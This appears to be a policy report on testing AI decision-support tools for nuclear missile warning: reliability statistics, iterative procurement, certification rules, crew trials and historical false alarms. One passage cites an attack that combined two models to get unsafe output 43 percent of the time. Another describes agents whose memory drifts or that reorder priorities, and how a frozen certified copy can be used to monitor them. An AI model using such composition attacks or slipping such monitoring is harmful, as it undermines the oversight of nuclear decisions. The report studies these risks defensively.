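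Suppose 10 of the year's 1,000 harmless events are ambiguous, such as sunlight reflected off high cloud, and these cause all the tool's false alarms. In a trial without the tool, operators mistake 10 percent of all harmless events for threats, but 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. A tester who multiplied the tool's overall false alarm rate by the operators' would expect 0.1 false alarms a year to get through, when the true figure would be 0.8.

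| Share of the tool's false alarms that operators pass | False alarms that get through each year | Chance that an alarm they pass is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | about 1 in 100 |
| 80% | 0.8 | about 1 in 800 |

The last column assumes that operators pass every real alarm.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the same problem in pairs of computer systems. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one system fails, the input was probably hard and the other system is more likely to fail too. In a civilian experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. Operators who see the tool's label before making their own judgement have an additional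 reason to repeat its mistake.

Testers can measure the share of the tool's false alarms that operators let through by showing operators many of these alarms, mixed with real threats. With only one false alarm a year, the service can't supply enough, so testers would have to simulate most of them. They couldn't be sure that the simulated false alarms would mislead people as often as real ones.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

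*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) mentions nuclear-warhead arming as one use of such software, but its calculations mostly concern systems like flight controls. If a system must have only a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

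Engineers could also try to estimate reliability by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. They also calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only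 an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

These arguments are strongest for software that runs continuously. Butler and Finelli accept that testers could demonstrate very high reliability for a system that rarely receives inputs, if they can run the inputs much faster than real time. A missile classifier might qualify, since a computer could process three million simulated events fairly quickly. A crew that judged one event a minute would need 50,000 hours to judge the same number, or about 25 years of full-time work.

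Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*) agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the answer key were right. If a simulator misrepresents an enemy's missile, running it three million times will not correct the error. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

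Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the classic argument to machine learning. Where very high confidence in a system is needed, they want its developers to test its critical parts and also thoroughly understand how they work, a condition that is hard to meet with a neural network.

### Other ways to gain confidence

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, disputes the view that measurement is hopeless. It argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Most other replies to that view combine testing with something else.

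Designers can restrict how people use the software so that it doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines for nuclear power stations never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting even that figure takes 30,000 demands without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, likewise argue for assuring the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". For example, a warning tool might reorder the tracks on a crew's screen but never hide one. Testers would have to check that the crew keeps reading to the bottom of the list, because the restriction works only if they do.

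Independent sensors are another safeguard. Littlewood and Rushby describe Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the backup is much simpler and hard-wired. Either can shut down the reactor, which is safe. Nuclear command has no equivalent safe action. If commanders respond to an alarm from either satellite or radar, they will act on more false alarms, but if they wait for both, they may miss an attack. Two sensors also provide less protection if their data pass through the same fusion software, because one fault in it could corrupt both.

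Engineers may be able to prove that a simple part of the system is correct, even if they can't do so for the classifier. Suppose a small program blocks the word "confirmed" unless reports from two sensors have arrived. Littlewood and Rushby show that the chance of failure for such a pair is no more than

*p*(complex part fails) × *p*(simple part has any fault)

If assessors know both probabilities, they can multiply them, because whether the small program has a fault doesn't depend on how hard the event is. If the complex software wrongly wrote "confirmed" once in 1,000 alerts, and the chance of a fault in the small program was 1 percent, the error would get through at most once in 100,000 alerts. In practice, assessors are unsure of both probabilities, and their doubts about one may be connected with their doubts about the other. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends mathematical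 proof as a complement to testing AI. But proofs apply to a formal description of the system, and nobody has a complete formal description of what a missile looks like to a satellite.

Years of service can provide far more evidence than a trial. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A warning tool's service record would contain thousands of harmless events but probably no attacks. The harmless events could support a claim that the tool's false-alarm rate is fairly low, at least until an update changed the software.

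### What small operator tests can support

Small tests are good at finding faults because one failure is enough to show that a fault exists. If 10 percent of operators misread an icon, a test with 20 operators has an 88 percent chance of including at least one who does. Engineers can then fix the icon without knowing how many people it would have misled.

Testers can also compare two designs in a few trials if the difference between them is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, warns that success rates of 60 and 70 percent over 20 trials each may differ only by chance. Two identical designs that succeed 65 percent of the time would differ by at least that much in about 60 percent of such comparisons. Eighteen successes against 10 would be much more convincing, with a *p* of about 0.014. The survey also describes a sequential method for comparing robot software over 10 to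 50 trials. Testers can stop once the answer is clear, which reduces the number of trials by up to 32 percent. They could use the same method in trials with crews if they choose the stopping rule in advance.

A small test can rule out high failure rates. Testers could give each of 14 crews one event that the tool has labelled wrongly. If all 14 catch the error, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one crew in five would accept that label under the same conditions. To lower the limit to one in 100, they would need 299 crews, which is probably more than any warning service has.

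## How iterative procurement affects assurance

In iterative procurement, a government buys a system as a series of releases, each shaped by users' experience of the last. A crew's clean record over 300 trials is evidence about the software version the crew used, which may be out of service within months. After each release, testers have to work out which results still apply and which trials to repeat.

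### How the Software Acquisition Pathway works

The Software Acquisition Pathway is the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software iteratively. The Department of Defense's instruction *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) governs it and covers custom software, including ordinary applications and code embedded in weapons. Programmes on the pathway bypass the joint requirements process that other programmes had to follow, and the Pentagon doesn't treat them as major acquisition programmes, however much they cost.

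Users get involved before development starts in earnest. The sponsor, the organisation that needs the software, approves a short statement of needs and draws up a user agreement with the programme manager. The agreement commits operators' time to explaining their work, trying out releases and supporting tests. It also states who decides which features come first, how often developers deliver, whether users accept a release, and whether the release is ready for operations. For a warning tool, the agreement could commit two crew members every Thursday and name the officer who can reject a release.

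Developers then build a minimum viable product, a basic version for users to try. For applications, the first version good enough for real operations must undergo appropriate operational testing and enter service within a year of the programme first committing money. New releases follow at least once a year, and the instruction encourages a faster pace. Embedded software follows the schedule of the weapon it is built into.

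At least once a year, the sponsor and users carry out a value assessment to judge whether the software has improved their work enough, and soon enough, to justify its cost. The Defense Acquisition University guidance page *Software Acquisition* suggests shorter assessments at demonstrations or releases.

A value assessment can show that people find the software useful, but it is weak evidence that they can tell when the software is wrong. A warning crew might rate a tool highly because it has halved their false alarms, without knowing that it would miss a type of missile nobody has fired yet. The Department of Defense instruction says that test results should inform the assessment, which would help if the tests included crews. But it also calls for testing to be automated as far as practicable, even for user acceptance, and an automated test can't show whether a tired officer will believe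 a wrong label. A programme could therefore meet its users every week and still release an update without watching a crew work with it.

### Shorter deadlines in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the pathway across the department. His memo, quoted in AFCEA's *DoD Reaffirms Software Acquisition Pathway Use*, made it "the preferred pathway for all software development components" of business and weapon programmes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meeting the Software Challenge* describes the pathway as mandatory and reports critics' warnings that it could create its own problems. MeriTalk reports that the Army later required the pathway for its own software development and told managers to favour commercial products. The pathway's rules stayed the same, since Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no revision of the 2020 instruction.

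Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 went further, requiring the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange with vendors for their latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as "a primary procurement criterion". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute. According to the memo, moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes the memo's main provisions.

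Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software on their networks. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence for an assurance case, so a model that the Air Force has certified may have to go through the whole process again in the Navy. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures.

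The 30-day deadline covers models that vendors release to the public, and none of the provisions Courtney quotes applies it specifically to nuclear command. It could still affect nuclear command indirectly through GenAI.mil, one of the memo's seven flagship projects, which is meant to provide AI tools at every classification level. Intelligence staff whose reports reach a nuclear conference could use these tools, and the models behind them could change several times a year without any nuclear programme approving the updates.

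Programmes can also share software. An instruction from the Department of War (2026), in force since 8 September, promotes software reuse to save time. If a warning programme reuses a classifier from an air defence system, the test results it inherits will be about aircraft and will provide little evidence of how well the classifier works on missiles.

### The case for frequent releases

Frequent releases let operators give developers feedback while changes are still cheap. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality* contrasts the pathway with older purchasing built around "rigid, hardware-focused timelines", and promises a first product in under a year. A warning crew that tries a prototype in the third month can point out that the screen doesn't show when the radar data last arrived. If the programme delivers only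 once, after five years, the crew may not notice the omission until the money has been spent.

Problems are also easier to diagnose in small releases. If the false-alarm rate doubles after a release with one change, engineers know which change to examine. With 40 changes, they may have to rebuild the tool several times to find the cause, and the search takes longer if the problem occurs only when two changes are combined.

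Repairs also reach users sooner. A fault found at a random point in a yearly release cycle waits six months on average for the next release, even if engineers fix it the same day. In a monthly cycle, the average wait is about two weeks.

Test evidence for a model can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because the world changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a model was trained or tested and the data it receives in use. For example, a company might begin launching rockets from a ship, or an adversary might deploy a missile with cooler exhaust. The classifier would be unchanged, but its tests wouldn't have included either event. A government that refuses every update therefore also accepts a risk, which grows over time.

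### What an update can break

Training a neural network to handle one event better can make it worse at another, because it uses the same weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, for many different inputs. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a fix usually lasts until somebody edits that part of the code. Engineers might train a tool in March to stop mistaking sunlit cloud for missiles, then bring those errors back in June by retraining it to recognise a new commercial rocket. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working.

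An overall score can miss this kind of damage. In the invented trial used earlier, the tool was wrong on 10 of 200 events. Imagine that its crew has used it for a year, has learned where it tends to fail, and catches 8 of the 10 errors. A new version is also wrong on 10 events, but only 5 of them are the same. If the crew still catches 80 percent of the familiar errors but only 20 percent of the new ones, this is what happens:

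| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 10 | 10 |
| Familiar errors the crew catches | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| New errors the crew catches | – | 1 of 5 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 5 |

The tool is as accurate as before, but the crew misses more than twice as many of its errors. The crew would probably adapt in time if it got feedback and the next release didn't shift the errors to different conditions again. Release notes can help by listing the conditions in which the tool now behaves differently, but a crew that receives them every month may stop reading them.

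Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that officers approve more of a system's recommendations both when it becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. A high approval rate doesn't show which has happened, so they recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. The same could be true of officials who approve software releases. After many uneventful updates, a board may review the next one only briefly. The test organisation could check for this by occasionally sending the board a test report with a known serious fault in it, with safeguards to keep that software version out of service.

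More releases don't necessarily mean more faults. If each monthly release has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that tests miss, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent. A single yearly release containing the same twelve changes could carry much the same risk. Its advantage is that testers can spend a whole year's crew time on one version.

### Certifying a fixed configuration

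By contrast, American rules for the software in nuclear weapon systems require permission for every change. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119, 2020, amended 2022) allows only certified configurations into service. The Air Force Safety Center certifies each release as a whole and may reject one with known faults, even if the developers promise to fix them later.

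The strictest rules cover "nuclear critical" software, which can start or alter the signals that ready a weapon for use, or block a command to make it safe. This software has to pass a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, in which an organisation independent of the developers in management, funding and technical work checks that the software performs its authorised functions and nothing else. The organisation also looks for sabotage. Its analysts write their own tests, rebuild the program from its source code, and compare the result bit for bit with what the developers delivered. They don't tell the developers how they test, and the developers can't hire them for at least three years.

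A less demanding analysis, also independent, checks that software works as required but doesn't search for sabotage. It applies, for example, to components that pass targeting data along. For smaller changes, the developers can run regression tests themselves. The Safety Center decides which kind of check a change needs, guided by rules like these:

| What changes | What it normally triggers |
|---|---|
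| Nuclear critical software | A new cross-check analysis, including every component that interfaces with the modified software |
| The processor or build tools, with the same source code | A cross-check analysis focused on the effects of the move |
| Nothing in the nuclear critical source code, but the program has to be rebuilt | Regression tests, plus evidence that the critical software is identical |
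| Other software that exchanges data with it | Regression tests, if an effect on nuclear functions is unlikely |
| Many small changes over several releases | Regression tests, and possibly a new independent analysis |

A neural network would have trouble meeting these rules. The manual calls for source code to be "intelligible and easily audited", and nobody can audit millions of weights by reading them. It also defines software to include data files and external parameters that affect a weapon's operation, so retraining would probably count as a software change. A bit-for-bit comparison could confirm that the weights in service are the ones the analysts tested, but not that the training data was free of tampering.

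The manual's list of functions covers targeting, arming, launching, releasing, authorising, monitoring and making safe, but not missile warning. The warning satellites have their own certification under classified directives, as Hays describes. The manual also exempts software for planning aircraft missions, on the grounds that a person shows intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. By the same reasoning, a machine learning tool that recommended targets could escape certification if an officer typed in its suggestions.

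The manual also defines safety too narrowly for a warning tool, mainly as the prevention of unauthorised signals. Software that perfectly carried out a president's order to strike would count as safe even if the order was based on a false warning. The manual's procedure is more useful to testers of decision support, who could adopt its independent analysts, secret tests and list of what each kind of change triggers.

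A 2022 attachment offers a compromise between fixed and frequently updated software. In continuous delivery, developers send each update to users as soon as it passes automated checks. Programmes may not use this method for nuclear critical software, but they may use it for other software in the same weapon system if data flow only from the critical part to the rest and automatic regression tests run on every release. Programmes should find more resources for these tests rather than cut them to meet a deadline.

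A decision support tool could fit this design by reading data from the critical systems and never sending any back. However, an officer would read the tool's screen and then operate those systems, so the tool could still affect them through the officer. Only a trial with users could show what effect the tool has on the officer's actions.

Safety staff were rewriting the manual in June 2025 (Air Force Materiel Command, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025), so the details of these rules may have changed.

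### What evidence survives an update

The first step after an update is change analysis, in which engineers list everything that differs from the last version and work out which earlier results depended on it. For a warning tool that testers have assessed alone, with a crew, and against a crew working alone, the outcome might look like this:

| Change | Results that should still hold | What to repeat |
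|---|---|---|
| New wording on the screen | Crew alone, tool alone | Crew with tool |
| New alert threshold | Crew alone, the tool's score for each event | Crew with tool, after recalculating the tool's hit and false-alarm rates from the saved scores |
| Retrained classifier | Crew alone | Tool alone, crew with tool |
| New sensor feed | Possibly none | All three |

The results for the crew alone remain valid after most updates to the tool, but they also become outdated, because crews rotate and people who rely on the tool may lose skills that the original crews had.

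Trials of the tool alone are easy to repeat. Testers keep a set of scenarios that the developers have never seen, run the old and new versions on it, and compare the results event by event, because two versions can make the same number of errors on different events. If developers learn the detailed results every month, they will gradually adjust the tool to those scenarios, even without seeing them. Testers can slow this by reporting the type of fault without the scenario that exposed it, much as the Air Force's cross-check analysts do, and by replacing some of the scenarios each year.

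If one crew can complete 20 trials in a day, 300 trials take 15 crew-days. Repeating all of them for every monthly release would take 180 crew-days a year. Because crews remember scenarios, the trials would also need up to 3,600 new ones a year. A single crew could finish one round in three working weeks, which would fit within a 30-day deadline but leave little time to write the scenarios, score the results or fix any problems.

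A cheaper plan would be a full trial once a year and 60 trials for each of the other eleven releases:

15 + 11 × 3 = 48 crew-days

Running fewer trials makes rare failures easier to miss. If an update introduces a failure that affects 5 percent of events, 60 trials have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If it affects 1 percent, the chance is only 45 percent. Testers can improve the odds by choosing many of the 60 events from those on which the old and new versions disagree, but the results would then no longer fairly estimate the everyday failure rate.

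Adding up the year's results is misleading because it assumes that no update changed how the crew and tool fail, which the trials were supposed to test. By the end of the year, crews would have completed 960 trials. If none had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent. But only 60 of those trials would involve the current release, and on their own they would support a limit of about 5 percent.

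Staged release can provide more evidence before everyone depends on the new version. At first, the new version might process live data in the background while crews see only the old version's output. With 20,000 harmless heat events a year, it would process about 1,700 in a month. If the two versions disagreed on 1 percent of them, experienced operators would have about 17 events to examine. This is a good check on false alarms, but not on missed attacks.

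One crew could start using a new version before the others. But a warning service has few crews, so a month's trial with one of them would reveal only common problems. Crews using different versions might also report the same launch differently, so anyone who receives both reports needs to know which version each crew used.

If an update fails, the service needs to be able to roll back to the previous version. That version has to work with current data feeds, and crews have to remember how it behaves, so testers should rehearse the switch. Rolling back can't withdraw a report that has already reached a commander.

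Evidence should also have an expiry date. A warning service might decide that the results of a crew trial are valid for twelve months but lapse sooner if developers retrain the model, a new sensor comes into use, half the crew members change, or the incoming data move outside a stated range. Somebody must be responsible for each condition and have the authority to act on it. The service must also decide in advance what happens when evidence expires. Crews could go back to working without the tool, provided they had kept practising this. If the date fell during a crisis, commanders would be under pressure to extend it, so the service should schedule new trials well before the old ones lapse.

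### Agents whose evidence ages without an update

Version numbers are a poor guide to change in agents, which can retain information from one task to the next. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out how well established methods suit agents in military command and control. The Pentagon launched such a system, Agent Network, in June 2026 to search intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind existing tests and argue that agents weaken all of them. Their examples are hypothetical and come from conventional operations:

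| Assumption | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide its behaviour into classes and sample each | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack look like the same kind of action |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally's system joins after certification |
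| Repeated trials are comparable | Two staffs enter the same problem and receive different plans |
| Evidence stays current until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory builds up while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it has misread the commander's intent |
| Parts behave in combination as they did alone | Supply, strike and surveillance plans each work but assume different troop positions |
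| A person can supervise it | It proposes changes faster than an officer can check them |

The fifth assumption matters most for procurement. In one example, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea across several watches. It passes observations and its own inferences to the next officer without distinguishing between them. In a warning centre, a guess the agent made on Monday could look like an established fact by Thursday. Nobody would have installed an update, so a rule that requires retesting after updates wouldn't apply. Rolling back the software wouldn't fix the problem if the agent kept its memory.

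As one remedy, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent and giving it a sample of the live inputs that the fielded agent receives. Testers first need to know how much the frozen copy's output varies between runs on the same inputs. If two runs of the frozen copy disagree about the most urgent track on 4 of 100 watches, but the frozen and fielded copies disagree on 19, the fielded agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The difference could trigger a new trial. Other options include plans that approve a limited range of changes in advance, and expiry conditions with a named owner.

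Replacing one part of an agent system can also invalidate tests of the whole. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied in less than 3 percent of attacks when used alone. The experiment did not involve command and control, but it is a good reason to retest the whole system after replacing a component, even if the new component has passed its own tests.

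The review concludes that the documented methods can't support broad claims about how an agent will behave in service. As methods mature, they may support narrower claims, for example that an agent is fit for one advisory role under stated conditions. The review excludes traditional machine learning, so its conclusions don't apply directly to a simple missile classifier. It also covers only published methods and didn't test any agents.

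For the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues develop claims that testers could try to support, but they don't assess human supervision. One reason they give is that supervision is a property of the operator and the system together, so evidence about it requires experiments with people, which their collection of testing practices doesn't cover. They also argue that testers need a stable performance baseline first, because testers can't judge whether an operator trusts an agent too much without knowing how reliable the agent is.

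The second reason is partly sound, but waiting for a stable agent could postpone trials with people indefinitely. Operators influence what an agent remembers, for instance by correcting some of its inferences and not others, so its stability partly depends on them. Testers could freeze an agent, including its memory, and measure how often crews notice its errors. The result would soon be out of date, but it would at least show whether crews could supervise the agent on the day of the trial.

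### Who decides when to retest

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules cover how programme offices should manage an AI system that changes. They invented two programmes, one buying an AI system and the other conventional software, and followed both through the documents and decisions of the planning phase. At each point, they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what the AI programme needed.

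The rules covered modular development and general cybersecurity well. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was produced, deciding when to retrain it, and handling gradual loss of performance. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps, but in separate documents that a programme office has to find and interpret. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway and changing the documents that programmes already have to write.

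The study compares documents, so it can't show what programme offices do in practice. A careful office may set strict triggers for retraining without being told to. Lugo and Davis also omit DoD Manual 5000.101 and the 2025 guidebook on developmental testing from their list of main documents. The manual covers monitoring and rollback, so the guidance on both may be somewhat better than the study suggests. Their central criticism would still be valid, because an office could complete all the pathway's planning documents without writing down what would trigger a new trial.

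A warning programme could write those triggers into its user agreement without waiting for new policy. The agreement must already commit operators' time and specify who decides whether a release is ready. It could also reserve 48 crew-days a year for trials, list the changes that require a full retest, and let a named officer hold back a release if no crew is available to test it.

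## Practical barriers to realistic tests

A realistic test needs more than reserved crew time and an officer who can hold back a release. The most convincing trial of a warning tool would put a simulated attack on a crew's own screens during an ordinary shift, without telling anyone. In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) accidentally did almost exactly this.

### Simulated attacks on live systems

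On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass missile attack got into the live warning computers at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what happened next in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed up through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*.

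NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, and its staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, also received some sensor data directly. Within a minute they noticed that satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the President, and decided less than six minutes after the first alarm that it was false. Fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off during the incident, but no nuclear-armed aircraft did.

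Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an undated Space Force article, gives a more alarming version in which command centres notified the President and both American and Soviet forces raised their readiness. Brown's memo is probably better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the incident, although he had an interest in reassuring Carter. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the warning system the following year, also reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that nobody had ever convened the conference that includes the President.

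Brown told Carter that the risk of a repeat had been eliminated by a new rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system without first coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them. But NORAD kept using the live system for other tests. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into NORAD's messages to other command posts, where they appeared as attacking missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. To find the fault, NORAD ran the live system again in the same configuration. On 6 June the fault recurred, false attack reports went out, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

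The lasting remedy was a separate test facility in Colorado Springs. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes it as a functional equivalent of the computers in the mountain, built for $16 million, where engineers could develop and stress test software without touching the live system. According to Hart and Goldwater, it was physically and electrically separate and began operating in September 1980. Officials approved it in under two months, though such approvals normally took 12 to 18 months.

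GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, and the public record suggests that it hasn't. Smith says that an 18-member unit now isolates about 150 tests and exercises a year from live operations, and that none has caused an incident since 1980. That is the unit's own claim, but a repeat on the scale of 1979 would have been hard to hide. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false alarms with other causes had continued (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

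Separation also makes tests less realistic. A copy of the system doesn't contain the live system's broken parts, so the new facility could not have reproduced the chip failure of June 1980. People may also be able to tell from the safeguards that they are in a test. Before June 1980, NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, which is why one bad chip could produce a false warning of a mass attack. NORAD then switched to a format that nobody could mistake for a warning. The unit that Smith describes similarly keeps all participants on a conference call so that everyone knows what the others are doing. These precautions are sensible, but people who know they are in an exercise will probably expect an attack, and expectations change how readily people report rare events.

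A more realistic simulation would also be more dangerous if its data reached live displays. A full trial of a data fusion tool would need simulated satellite and radar data that match, so the contradictions that helped officers recognize the false alarm in 1979 would be missing.

Machine learning adds another way for test data to leak into real operations. If engineers retrain a tool on its own logs, simulated attacks left in those logs could become mislabeled training examples. An agent that keeps a memory could carry a record of a simulated launch from an exercise into the next real shift. Testers can reduce both risks by running trials on a separate copy of the tool and deleting that copy's memory and logs from any system that goes back into service.

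### Missing and secret data

Test facilities can protect the live system, but they still need data to display. No recordings of real attacks exist, but many harmless events have looked threatening. According to Hart and Goldwater, in 1979 and the first half of 1980 officers held 147 low-level conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, and another 3,703 routine ones.

Some of the events closely resembled an attack. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One missile's early path was consistent with an impact in the United States, and officers convened a threat assessment conference. A recording of that launch would be more useful to testers than most simulations, because the missile, the sensors and the ambiguity were real.

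At that rate, the service would collect about 98 possibly threatening events a year. If crews using a new tool judged a year of recordings without a false report, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 percent on their false-alarm rate for such events. The figures are more than 45 years old, and today's sensors will produce a different number, but the calculation shows that ordinary service records could be useful for testing.

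Secrecy limits who can use recordings of real launches, which can reveal what American sensors detect and miss, so developers without clearances have to work with substitutes. The military could run an outside developer's model on secret recordings in a secure building and release only the scores. This would protect the data, but a developer who learns only that the tool missed six launches will struggle to fix it.

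Simulations can replace missing data on real attacks, but they may share their designers' mistakes. For example, intelligence analysts might overestimate how brightly a new missile burns. If engineers used that estimate to simulate launches for training, and testers used it to simulate launches for the test, the tool would do well because both simulations contained the same error. A second, independently built simulator won't help if it relies on the same intelligence report. Crews who train on the simulator may also learn to recognise its launches, and then do worse with real ones.

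Testers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can measure how much it matters by varying the doubtful assumption. An invented example might look like this:

| Brightness of the simulated missile, compared with the estimate | Launches the crew and tool report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 40% | 22% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. But a commander who sees all the rows, instead of a single score of 98 percent, knows to ask analysts whether the missile might be 40 percent dimmer than they think, and the analysts may be able to answer.

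The National Academies recommended that the Air Force invest in synthetic data and in digital twins, which are detailed computer models of particular equipment. They also noted that aircraft and other platforms using machine learning need to record their sensor data in a usable form and send it back for retraining. Older nuclear systems may be unable to do this. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), which describes a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, concludes that much of the American system is too old to support AI in operations at present. The military is replacing parts of it, so programme managers could require the new equipment to record sensor data in a usable form.

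The data problem is worse for planning tools. Workshop participants wanted these tools to rely on ground truth, meaning confirmed facts, rather than theory. Analysts can eventually confirm where a missile landed, but rarely how a foreign leader would have responded to an option nobody chose.

### Crews, seniority and rank

Trials also need the same crews as the duty roster. A warning post with two 12-hour shifts a day needs 730 crew shifts a year. If five crews share them, each works 146. The 48 crew-days a year suggested earlier for testing monthly releases would add about ten days for each crew, or one for every 15 shifts. These days could fit in principle, but illness, leave and training already take up much of the spare time. Commanders will be tempted to send whichever crew they can best spare, at a convenient time, so the results will be weak evidence of how crews perform in a short-staffed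 week.

Senior people are even harder to schedule. Of the 150 or so tests and exercises that Smith's unit supports each year, only a handful involve the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior decision-makers. Staff officers usually stand in for them, which weakens any conclusion about how the tool's output affects the final decision. Former officials could be better substitutes, since many have taken part in real crises and have more time. However, they may overrule a general or a machine more easily than someone in office would, because they no longer risk their careers by doing so.

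When senior people do attend, their rank can change what everyone else says. Airlines learned this from accidents such as the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173. The captain was so occupied with a landing gear problem that the aircraft ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. Investigators faulted him for not monitoring the fuel, and the other two crew members for failing to grasp the danger or make it clear to him. Airlines began training junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen.

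A junior warning operator who doubts an alert may have to contradict both the software and a superior who has already accepted it. If testers record only the crew's final report, they can't distinguish reluctance to speak up from automation bias. They can do so by having each person enter a private judgement before the crew discusses the event. In a hypothetical trial with 100 wrong alerts, junior operators might privately doubt 60 but persuade their crews to question only 25. A clearer display would do little about the other 35, because the operators already doubted those alerts.

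Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern about training. Command post staff had quickly recognised the June 1980 data as false, but there "seemed to be an air of confusion" afterwards. The senators asked whether crews could have handled a real attack preceded by stray data, and whether their training struck the right balance between checklists and judgement. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was then studying weaknesses in how people and machines worked together in the warning system. This is a rare public record of such research on a nuclear warning system in service, but the senators' report gives no results.

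### When people fear the test

The consequences of a poor score can distort test results even more than rank does. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests, sometimes by text message. At its height, the investigation covered about half of the base's launch officers, including some who knew about the cheating but did not report it.

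The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders expected perfect scores and used them in deciding whom to promote. After visiting the missile bases, Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, concluded that officers had cheated to get 100 percent, not just to pass. When the Air Force retested its launch officers, the great majority passed, so most apparently knew the material. But the cheating had made the scores useless for finding out which officers struggled, or with which procedures.

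These were written tests of launch procedures and involved no decision support software. Still, a trial of a warning tool would create similar incentives if commanders could see each operator's results. Crews might tell their friends which scenarios to expect, and testers would mistake the improved results for rapid learning. Operators might report every track as "unconfirmed", because caution is easy to defend afterwards. They would also be reluctant to admit misreading the display, and such errors are among the most useful things a tester can learn about.

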